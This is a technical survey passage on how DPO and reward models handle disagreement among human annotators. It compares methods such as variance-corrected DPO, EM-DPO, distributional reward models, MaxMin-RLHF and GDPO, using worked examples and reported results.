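Suppose 60% of anonymous labels favour answer A over answer B. Everyone might slightly prefer A, by 0.41 points, or 80% of people might prefer A by 1.10 points while the other 20% prefer B by 10. Both populations produce the same 60–40 split, but the average score favours A by 0.41 points in the first and B by 1.12 points in the second. Collecting more anonymous labels would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't show which population produced it.

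Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two answers and two types of annotator, no method can reliably rank answers by average score from a bounded number of anonymous labels. The result holds for any model of choice in which the probabilities change continuously with the scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a narrower version.

One of the proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's scores by 100, and adds 99 completely indifferent people for each original member. The average scores stay the same, but 99% of the labels are now coin flips. With a large enough multiplier, a dataset of any fixed size becomes almost impossible to distinguish from one made entirely of coin flips, whatever the original ranking was. A method that beat chance for every population would therefore have to recover every possible ranking from essentially the same random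 labels.

A ranking learned from anonymous labels can still be right. DPO follows the Borda count, which agreed with the average score on most of the Pew questions, and the reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average score on nine in ten test pairs. But a developer who has only the labels cannot check whether the ranking is right.

### Two labels from the same person

DPO treats the population as if it were one person with the average scores. In other words, it replaces the average of σ(score gap) with σ(average score gap). The two differ because votes understate strong preferences. A Taylor expansion gives a better approximation, which Shirali and colleagues use in a method called first-order corrected DPO:

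P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(g) + (α/2) · σ″(g) · V

Here g is the gap in implicit reward between A and B, V is the variance of the score gap across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The expansion gives α = 1, and setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO. Since σ″(g) has the opposite sign to g, the new term pulls the predicted vote towards an even split, as disagreement does to real votes.

Anonymous labels can't supply V either. Shirali and colleagues prove this for methods that minimise a sum of losses over the individual labels, which include most practical ones. But V can be estimated if each person labels two pairs and the dataset links the two labels. Developers first train a separate model to predict how likely one person is to make any given two choices. They then apply it to the same pair twice. Write J(A, A) for the chance that someone would choose A both times, and J(A, B) for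 the chance of choosing A and then B. The overall share of votes for A is p = J(A, A) + J(A, B), and

V = (J(A, A) − p²) / σ′(g)²

If everyone had the same scores, J(A, A) would equal p² and V would be zero. In the summary example, a person asked twice would choose medium over long both times with probability 35.7%, while two different people would both do so with probability 25.3%. Dividing the difference, 0.104, by σ′(0)², which is 0.0625, gives a variance of 1.7.

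The true variance is 3.6, so the approximation misses much of the disagreement when preferences are this strong. With V held at 1.7 and α at 1, the 50.3% win rate for medium summaries still implies a slightly positive gap, and the corrected method would favour them. α would have to be above 2.4 to reverse the order.

A larger α also helped in Shirali and colleagues' own test, a toy problem with 40 possible answers and three types of annotator. Ordinary DPO favoured compromise answers, whereas the best model would favour answers on either side of them. Setting α to 1 shifted the preference to those answers, and larger values brought the output closer to the best model's. Shirali and colleagues did not test the correction on a language model.

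### Labels from every type

If every type labels every pair, there is a loss that leads to the best model for average satisfaction, given enough data. Suppose there are n equally common types. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each type's odds of choosing A over B are the exponential of its score gap. To get the odds that they all choose A rather than all choose B, multiply the types' odds together, which adds up the gaps in the exponent. Therefore

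P(all choose A, given that all agree) = σ(n · average score gap)

The average score gap could not be determined from the anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues replaced it with the gap in implicit reward, g, and minimised −log σ(n · g) on pairs where every type chose A. Where every type chose B, they reversed the sign of g. The loss on all other pairs is zero. For the reward model in the second row of the table, they used the same loss but replaced g with the gap in the model's scores.

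In the summary example, all three types choose long over medium 6.9% of the time and medium over long 2.5% of the time. Medium narrowly wins the ordinary vote, but the unanimous votes favour long by 2.7 to 1, which matches the average scores. However, the types agree on only 9.4% of these pairs, and on only 1.8% of pairs that compare short with long. They agree only because annotators sometimes choose the answer they value less. Without these mistakes, no pair in this example would be unanimous and the loss would have no training data.

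Shirali and colleagues consider losses that depend on a pair only through the types' labels and the probabilities that the trained and reference models give the two answers. They prove that, with more than three types, any such loss that always leads to the best model given enough data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can use those pairs only by accepting an approximation, such as the variance correction, or by training something other than the language model on them.

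The Llama experiment had three types, so the theorem does not cover it, and it did not measure the effect of discarding data. The simulated types kept voting until they agreed, which gave every pair a usable label. With the scores in the summary example, this would take an average of 11 rounds for a pair of medium and long summaries and 57 for a pair of short and long ones. Real people would tend to repeat their first answer, so they would leave much less usable data. The gain of 4.3 points therefore shows what the loss can achieve with a full dataset.

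### A reward model for each type

Explicit reward models, one for each type, can use every label because disagreement between types does not interfere with learning each type's scores. Shirali and colleagues suggest training these models separately, averaging their scores for each answer, and using the averages to relabel the preference pairs. DPO can then train the language model on the new labels without reinforcement learning. They did not try this, but they cite another study in which relabelling followed by DPO worked well.

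The new labels have to preserve the size of the score gaps. In the summary example, the average score for long is higher than for medium by 1/3, so long should win 58% of the new labels. If long won every time, DPO's gap would grow without limit, as it does for a pair with a single label. Reward model distillation could avoid this by fitting the language model's gap directly to the averaged scores.

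This approach gives up much of DPO's simplicity. Developers must train and store a reward model for every type, and they need to know which type each annotator belongs to. A type with few annotators may supply too few labels to train a good model. The average also assumes that every type chooses equally consistently. If one type makes fewer mistakes, its reward model will learn larger reward gaps, and that type will seem to care more.

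Having a separate reward model for each type does make the compromise easier to inspect and change. Shirali and colleagues note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer could do this by changing the weights in the average and relabelling the pairs, without asking annotators anything new.

### Types that nobody recorded

Preference datasets rarely record each annotator's type, and the relevant types may not match any demographic category. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, try to infer the types from the labels. Their method, EM-DPO, assumes that the number of hidden types is fixed and that an annotator's type is unrelated to which prompts they see.

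EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit hidden groups. EM-DPO starts with one copy of the language model for each type, then alternates between two steps. The first step estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices. The second trains each copy by DPO, giving more weight to labels from annotators who are more likely to belong to that copy's type.

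This produces a separate model for each type, but a developer who doesn't know a user's type still needs a single model. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the one that minimises the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the average score it would get from its own best model, minus the average score it gets from the shared one. Adding a constant to all of a type's scores doesn't change its regret, but it can change which model maximises the lowest average score across types.

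In the summary example, ignoring the KL penalty, writing only medium summaries protects the worst-served type but leaves each of the two strong types 3 points below its favourite. Writing half short summaries and half long ones minimises the largest regret, leaving the strong types 2 points below their favourites and the third type 1 point below. This mix also gives the highest possible average satisfaction here, but in other cases minimising the largest regret can conflict with maximising average satisfaction.

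Chidambaram and colleagues tested their method on simulated annotators whose answers followed opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret was 1.73 with their method and 3.18 with ordinary DPO. Choosing at random among the models for the different types gave 3.54, worse than either.

There is also a case for asking annotators to choose among more than two answers. Two groups with opposite rankings can split evenly on every pair, just as indifferent annotators would, but a single choice among three answers can reveal the division. For example, half the annotators might score answers A, B and C at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half at −3, 0 and 3. When each person picks the best of the three, B gets only 4.7% of the votes, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent.

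Chidambaram and colleagues take the general proof from econometrics. It assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features of the answers, and shows that one three-way choice per person is then enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, given unlimited people and sufficiently varied answers. Many two-way choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows as features are added, and a realistic reward model would have a very large number of features.

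They tested this idea on simulated annotators with three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice. With two-way choices, EM-DPO's best models for the two opposite types ranked 51.5% and 55.0% of test pairs correctly. With three-way choices, both scored 58.4%, though accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types scored between 71% and 77%, so EM-DPO was still far from recovering the types even with three-way choices.

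### Measuring strength of feeling

Other methods look for the missing strength of preference without trying to identify types. *MixDPO* assumes that people agree on which answer is better but differ in how sharply they choose. Ordinary DPO multiplies the log-ratio gap h by a fixed β. MixDPO multiplies it by a random positive number s and learns the distribution of s during training. Its loss on a pair is

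−log(average of σ(s · h) over s)

Because s is always positive, the predicted chance that A wins is above 50% exactly when h is positive. The model therefore cannot represent two types of annotator who want opposite answers, and it would still rank medium summaries first in the summary example. *MixDPO* acknowledges that it models differences in the strength of preferences but not in their direction.

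On PRISM, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of comparisons with its SFT model after DPO and 62.3% after MixDPO with a gamma distribution for s. But on HH-RLHF, the gamma version won only 58.2%, compared with 69.3% for DPO. A version with a log-normal distribution beat DPO on both datasets, winning 59.6% on PRISM and 71.7% on HH-RLHF. These win rates measure the general quality of the answers, so they don't show whether the model served people with opposing preferences any better.

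Response times may give more direct evidence of how much people care. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person's leaning moves at random but drifts towards the answer they value more, at a speed equal to the score gap v. They choose when it reaches a boundary at b or −b. The chance that they choose the answer they value more is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a choice sharpness of 2b. The average decision time is (b/v) · tanh(bv), so people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster.

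With the scores in the summary example and b at 0.5, people who strongly want long summaries would choose between medium and long in about two-thirds of the time the others take. Response times therefore distinguish their votes from the others', even though the dataset doesn't identify anyone. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the weighted votes average out to the population's average score gap.

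One anonymous choice per person is enough, provided everyone has the same b, which the method estimates from the response times. If scores are also weighted sums of known features, the distortion falls to 1 with unlimited data, so no average satisfaction is lost. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which covers choices alone.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 98 people's choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They used cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare the direction of the estimated preference with the average of the participants' individual preferences. Their method reached about 0.998, while a Bradley–Terry model of the choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores are very close to 1, and the preferences had only two components, one for money and one for delay.

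Nobody has yet shown that this works for training language models, and standard preference datasets do not record response times. An annotator comparing two long answers may spend most of the time reading, so response time might depend more on their length than on how much the person cares. The assumption of a shared b is also demanding, because a cautious person with a strong preference could look like someone nearly indifferent. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems.

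Developers could also ask annotators to rate the answers as well as rank them. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose several ways to use the gap between two ratings. One of them, ML-RDPO, minimises

−log σ(βh) + (d − βh)² / (2s²)

where d is the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected answer's, and s² is now a setting for how noisy the ratings are. The first term is the DPO loss, and the second pulls the gap in implicit reward towards the gap in ratings. The known guarantees for methods that use only rankings become exponentially weaker as the range of possible scores grows. Accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence.

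Viano and colleagues assume that a single set of scores underlies both the rankings and the ratings, so their theory covers strength of preference but not disagreement. They used GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. In tests with Mistral-7B, ML-RDPO outperformed DPO even when only half the training pairs had ratings.

The squared term could be useful for contested pairs too. If several people rated the same two answers, the term would be smallest at their average rating gap. That gap is the right target for average satisfaction if everyone uses the rating scale the same way. In the summary example, the squared term would favour long over medium by 1/3, while the ranking term would still pull slightly towards medium. The result would depend on s². Viano and colleagues did not test the method on people who disagree.

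### Subtracting a declared bias

BA-DPO, or bias-adjusted DPO, requires the developer to name the attribute on which annotators differ. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator a number, t, for how much that person leans towards answers with the attribute. If the attribute is length, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(βh + t · x)

where x is 1 if only the preferred answer is long, −1 if only the rejected answer is long, and 0 otherwise. When someone with a high t chooses a long answer, t already accounts for part of the choice, so the language model learns less from it. After training, the developer keeps the language model and discards the values of t. The method trains only one language model, whereas EM-DPO trains one for each type.

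The votes show how annotators' leanings differ from one another but not how large they are on average. Lowering every t by the same amount c, and raising the model's implicit reward for long answers by c, leaves every predicted vote unchanged. But it multiplies the model's odds of giving a long answer instead of an otherwise equivalent short one by exp(c/β), which is about 20 when β is 0.1 and c is 0.3. The developer must therefore decide how common long answers should be, for example by keeping the reference model's rate or aiming for half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that cannot be made from the labels.

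To test the method, they signed answers with first names that suggest a particular gender and race, and simulated annotators who favoured some groups of names. After DPO, a model that began with an even balance used the favoured kind of name 96% of the time. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of this shift. With real annotators and length as the attribute, it removed about half of the lengthening DPO caused.

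Removing a preference makes sense when it should not count, as with a preference for names associated with one race. The three simulated types in the Llama experiment, however, have preferences only about length. BA-DPO would treat these preferences as bias, while Shirali and colleagues wanted to average them. A single number for how much someone favours long answers also could not describe the type that prefers medium-length answers.

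## Disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

In Shirali and colleagues' simulation, explicit reward models ranked answers much better than DPO did, but the simulated annotators disagreed only about length. Testing reward models on real disagreement requires several people's labels for each pair, and public datasets had usually merged these into one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the separate labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*.

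In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They picked the better answer or called a tie, and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of 1 as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They counted a pair as disputed if people favoured different answers and at least one preference was significant. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the samples with the most disagreement.

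In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a looser definition that includes pairs where every preference was slight. They found that annotators made opposite choices on 46% of MultiPref pairs. The rate depended heavily on what annotators were asked. When they judged only harmlessness, they agreed completely on 87% of pairs.

### Why the annotators disagreed

A disputed pair counts as contested only if the annotators wanted different things. Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each. A pair can have more than one cause, and the main ones are listed below.

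| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Two ways to "pretend you are a postgresql server" |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
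| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% | Two doubtful algorithms for a problem in number theory |

Most of these causes are differences in taste or interpretation. Even the errors are mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed and others may have thought unimportant. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and they agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

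*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotations reflect no stable preference. Two people who choose at random between a long answer and a short one can disagree just as two people with firm tastes do. Asking each person twice would help to distinguish random choices from firm tastes, but in both datasets different people judged each pair, once each.

### Reward models take sides

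Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on these datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. One version learned from each pair's majority label, and the other learned from every annotator's label separately. They then measured how confident each model was, on average, that people would prefer the answer it scored higher. On held-out pairs, the results were:

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority label | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority label | HelpSteer2, every label |
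|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Disputed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Disputed, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about disputed pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every label instead lowered confidence on both by about the same amount. The lower confidence reflected that people often disagree, but it did not distinguish the pairs they disagree about.

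With unlimited data, a flexible reward model's confidence would match the split among annotators on each pair. These held-out pairs show that it may not match on new pairs. Reinforcement learning would then amplify the error. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer, a reward model confidence of 66% in one answer would lead the trained model to favour it by odds of about 760 to 1.

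A good benchmark score doesn't solve the problem either. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models agree with 94% and 84% of the labels on two versions of RewardBench, a standard test. But it argues that reward models are oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers.

Language models used as judges also often pick a winner when annotators disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' test, one did so on 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs, compared with 73.1% of agreed ones. When annotators disagreed about whether the model should refuse a request, the judge favoured the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a language model labels the training pairs, DPO can learn these preferences, and an evaluation with a similar judge would then reward them.

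Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO, but its implicit reward is also a single number for each answer. The tie weights in PLC-DPO barely differed between disputed and unanimous MultiPref pairs, which suggests that DPO has the same weakness.

### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, which describe a bell curve. If people prefer A to B, the loss on the pair is

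−log Φ( (m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Another version, the categorical one, predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores, so its distribution can have more than one peak.

The spread is meant to capture differences between annotators that the data does not record. To measure them across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues used

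r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

A low r² suggests that something other than the text affects people's judgments. This was tested on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 on both together. The lower combined value revealed the mixture without any record of which pairs belonged to which half. This was an easy test, however, because the annotators had different instructions, which divide judgments much more sharply than most differences in taste do.

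On MultiPref, the same method was poor at finding individual disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The original bell-curve method scored 0.549 and predicted people's preferences only 53.3% of the time.

A vote shows only the ratio of the mean gap to the spread. A 60–40 split fits both a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 4. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

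Zhang and colleagues' own version uses more of what the annotators reported. It treats the score gap d between A and B as normally distributed, with

mean of d = m(A) − m(B)

variance of d = s(A)² + s(B)² − 2ρ · s(A) · s(B)

The correlation ρ accounts for people judging similar answers alike. During training, it rises with the share of annotators who called a tie. Values of d between −0.5 and 0.5 count as a tie, magnitudes from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and larger magnitudes as a significant preference. Training minimises the KL divergence between the predicted shares of these labels and the shares in the data. The cut-offs fix the scale of the scores, because doubling every score would turn some slight preferences into significant ones.

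When a pair's mean gap is zero, the model's predictions depend on the standard deviation of d. If it is 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts that 20% will call a tie, 23% will significantly prefer one answer and 23% will significantly prefer the other. A Bradley–Terry model would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases, although annotators are close to indifferent in the first and sharply divided in the second.

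To find disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculated

|m(A) − m(B)| − λ(s(A) + s(B))

where λ is a constant they tuned on separate data. A low value means that the spread is large relative to the gap, so a dispute is likely.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Original bell-curve method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
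| Zhang and colleagues' bell curve | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 ratings | – | 0.648 |

The classifier predicts how many annotators will give an answer each rating, and counts the answer as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. Even its score of 0.648 is modest. If the detection scores for disputed and agreed pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged a fifth of the agreed pairs would catch only about 38% of the disputed ones. But the new bell-curve version predicted preferences as well as Bradley–Terry, so detecting disagreement did not reduce accuracy.

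### Later tests

Fang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that adding a spread is not enough by itself. They trained reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, and the plain bell-curve model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. To fix this, they also label individual answers by whether each one clears a low bar and whether it clears a higher one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people think an answer clears the low bar while 50% think it clears the higher one, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2.

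With MultiPref as training data, these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, compared with 73.2% for the plain bell curve and 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry did slightly better on another benchmark, PPE-P, with 59.3% against 58.2%. The labels came from an AI judge's scores, not from several people's opinions of each answer, so it is unclear how much of the learned spread represents human disagreement.

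Wang and colleagues drop the bell curve because its single peak cannot show that annotators fall into separate camps. Their diffusion reward model starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a score for the answer. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of scores that can take any shape. On HelpSteer2, the model's helpfulness scores had separate peaks for 38% of answers whose human ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by two points or more, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The model therefore responds to disagreement, but it also produces separate peaks for many answers that people rated almost alike.

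### Caution and abstention

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and compared a safe answer with a harmful one for each. A standard reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Their categorical model did so 32.1% of the time when they compared average scores. When they instead compared the score at the bottom 1% of each answer's predicted range, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%. They did not train a chatbot on these scores.

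This rule penalises any answer that a few annotators might rate very badly, which makes sense for dangerous requests. If the question is whether to close a main street to cars, it would penalise both one-sided answers. It could favour a balanced answer, but it could also favour a bland one that nobody dislikes or finds useful.

A reward model can also abstain from uncertain comparisons. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertain outcome, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. This shows that the model's uncertainty helps predict its mistakes. It does not show that annotators disagreed about the discarded pairs, because the benchmark treats one answer in each pair as correct. When the model had to choose an answer for every pair, penalising uncertain answers improved its accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

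### MaxMin-RLHF

A spread shows that people disagree, but not who agrees with whom. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) replace the single reward model with one for each annotator type. They first try to prove that a single reward cannot serve diverse groups. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A over B 95% of the time, and the other 20% choose A 5% of the time. A reward model trained on all the labels predicts that people choose A 77% of the time, which is 18 percentage points too low for the majority and 72 too high for the minority.

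Chakraborty and colleagues generalise this to rewards that are weighted sums of features. The minimum error for a type of annotator grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the annotators shrinks. They then derive a minimum loss for that type when reinforcement learning uses the shared reward. If two types have different best models, any shared model is worse than the best model for at least one of them. Using several reward models cannot remove this conflict, but it lets a developer decide which type bears the loss.

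MaxMin-RLHF infers the types from annotators' choices much as EM-DPO does, but it trains reward models instead of language models and assigns each annotator wholly to one type. Reinforcement learning then aims to

maximise: the lowest average reward of any type − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

At each step, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest average reward and uses PPO to move the language model towards that type's preferences.

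In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so neither group had to compromise.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated annotators with different preferences. When one type outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model ranked 72% of the majority's test pairs correctly but only 42% of the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained Tulu2-7B and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's. Judged by the minority's standards, models trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of comparisons on three datasets, while those trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one mix of annotators won 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0%.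 MaxMin-RLHF also did slightly better by the majority's standards.

The gains look smaller against a single reward model trained on equal numbers of both types. This may be the fairer comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its types from an even mix. The single-reward model won 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6% by the minority's standards. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, too few to measure a gap of two or three points reliably.

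A deeper problem is that the method compares rewards between types. In the main-street example, the 60 residents score their side's answer at 1, the 40 shopkeepers score theirs at 3, and both groups score the opposing answer at 0. Ignoring the KL penalty, the lower of the two groups' average scores is highest when the model argues for closing the street 75% of the time, which gives each group 0.75. The result would be the same with 90 residents and 10 shopkeepers. Adding 1 to both of the shopkeepers' scores wouldn't change their choices, but the model would then argue for closing the street every time. EM-DPO avoids this problem by comparing each type's regret.

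### Group-robust DPO

Protecting the worst-served group does not require a reward model. Among the alternatives to standard RLHF, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. It applies the worst-group principle directly to losses such as DPO's. The basic aim is to

minimise: the largest average DPO loss of any group

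If one group chooses A 95% of the time and another chooses B 95% of the time, the larger of the two groups' losses is smallest when the gap in implicit reward between A and B is zero. This holds even if one group is ten times the size of the other, so the majority's size no longer decides the result. But, as with ties, a gap of zero leaves the odds of A over B the same as in the reference model.

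A low loss also means only that the model predicts a group's choices well, not that it gives the group's members what they want. A group that chooses at random has a loss of at least 0.69, reached only when the gap is zero. Including such a group would therefore hold the gap at zero, even if everyone else preferred A and the group's own members would not mind A. The developer must also know which group each label came from, or infer it as EM-DPO does. Group-robust DPO shows that reward-free training can protect minorities, but it leaves no separate scores to examine.

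### What a separate reward model makes possible

With an explicit reward model, a developer can examine and change how disagreement is handled before training the language model. If the reward model predicts a spread of scores, the developer can use it to pick out pairs for people to review. If there is a separate reward model for each type, the developer can change how much weight each type gets. A reward model can also abstain on uncertain pairs, which keeps them out of training. Developers can still use DPO, since they could filter or relabel the pairs first.

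The extra models cost money, and learning about disagreement requires more labels than ordinary preference training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the added computational and financial cost but urge developers to release every annotator's labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a detector on a dataset with several labels per pair is cheaper than collecting several labels for every new pair.

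Reinforcement learning can also exploit a reward model's mistakes. Fang and colleagues used reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small Llama model with PPO, and scored its answers with a larger reward model. Quality soon fell when the reward came from the plain bell-curve model or from a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, but not when the bell-curve model had the two extra labels. Because the larger reward model also gives a single score, this test could not show whether people who disagreed were better served.

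Even perfect scores would not settle what the model should say. Suppose the residents and shopkeepers also value a balanced answer at 0.5 each. The same scores then lead to four different policies:

| Rule | What the model says |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always argues for closing |
| Maximise average satisfaction | Always argues against closing |
| Maximise the lowest group average | Argues for closing 75% of the time and against it 25% |
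| Choose the answer with the highest minimum score | Always gives the balanced answer |

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work in social choice that treats combining preferences as a normative decision. A separate reward model lets a developer make that decision openly, but the people affected can object only if the developer tells them which rule it chose.

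## Survey answers from three countries

None of those four rules is designed to produce proportional output. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to train small language models to give each answer as often as survey respondents did in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. DPO left the models further from the survey shares than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had, while a supervised loss brought them closer.

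### Turning survey shares into preference pairs

The answers came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about global issues that records how each country's respondents answered. Yao and colleagues used 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased each question in several conversational styles and wrote a reply for each answer option. Every reply starts with one of six opinion tokens, which run from least to most agreement. For each preference pair, the researchers sampled the chosen reply's opinion in proportion to the country's survey answers, then picked the rejected reply at random from the other options.

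In one question on the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of survey respondents called it a "somewhat good job", 24% a "somewhat bad job" and 8% a "very bad job". Preference labels therefore favour "somewhat good" over "very bad" seven times as often as the reverse. Each label for "somewhat good" increases the gap in implicit reward between the two replies, and each label for "very bad" reduces it. At this ratio, the two effects balance when the gap is log 7, or about 1.95.

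The same holds for any two opinions. If p(y) is the survey share of opinion y, then y beats z in a share p(y)/(p(y) + p(z)) of their comparisons. This is what the Bradley–Terry model predicts when each opinion's score is log p(y), so one set of scores fits all the pairs. DPO's best model is then

q(y) = ρ(y) · p(y)^(1/β) / Z

The reference model is the SFT model, which has already learned from the chosen replies. If it matches the survey, ρ(y) equals p(y) and DPO raises each share to the power 1 + 1/β. With β at 0.1, the power is 11, and the odds of "somewhat good" over "somewhat bad" rise from 2.3:1 to about 11,000:1. Even a β of 1 would square the odds, because DPO would add the survey's preferences to a model that already reflects them.

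### What DPO did to minority opinions

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B with β set to 0.1. For each pair, they tracked the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. The margin rose during DPO when the chosen reply expressed the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling when it expressed the least common one.

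Yao and colleagues take the negative margins on these pairs as a sign that conflicting labels impair DPO, but a correct fit also requires negative margins here. When the label ranks "very bad" above "somewhat good", a model that predicts the 7-to-1 split exactly has a margin of −1.95. An explicit reward model fitted to the same labels would also score the minority's reply lower. The damage comes when a β of 0.1 amplifies this gap in the output, as it would under RLHF too, though Yao and colleagues did not test that.

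Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance between the survey shares and the probabilities the model gave to the opinion tokens. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, and is 0 when they match. On held-out test data, the distances were:

| Country | GPT-2: SFT | GPT-2: DPO | GPT-2: GDPO | Pythia: SFT | Pythia: DPO | Pythia: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
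| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO increased the distance in all six cases and more than doubled it for Pythia. Group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO), Yao and colleagues' own method, had the smallest distance in every case.

### How GDPO works

GDPO treats a reply as the result of two choices. The model first picks an opinion b, then writes a text y that expresses it:

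P(y) = sum over b of P(b) · P(y given b)

A supervised loss trains the choice of opinion. It minimises the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the opinion tokens and the survey shares, and also trains the model to write out the opinion in words. A DPO loss then trains the text, but with the chosen opinion already fixed:

−log σ( β log(π(chosen given b)/ρ(chosen given b)) − β log(π(rejected given b)/ρ(rejected given b)) )

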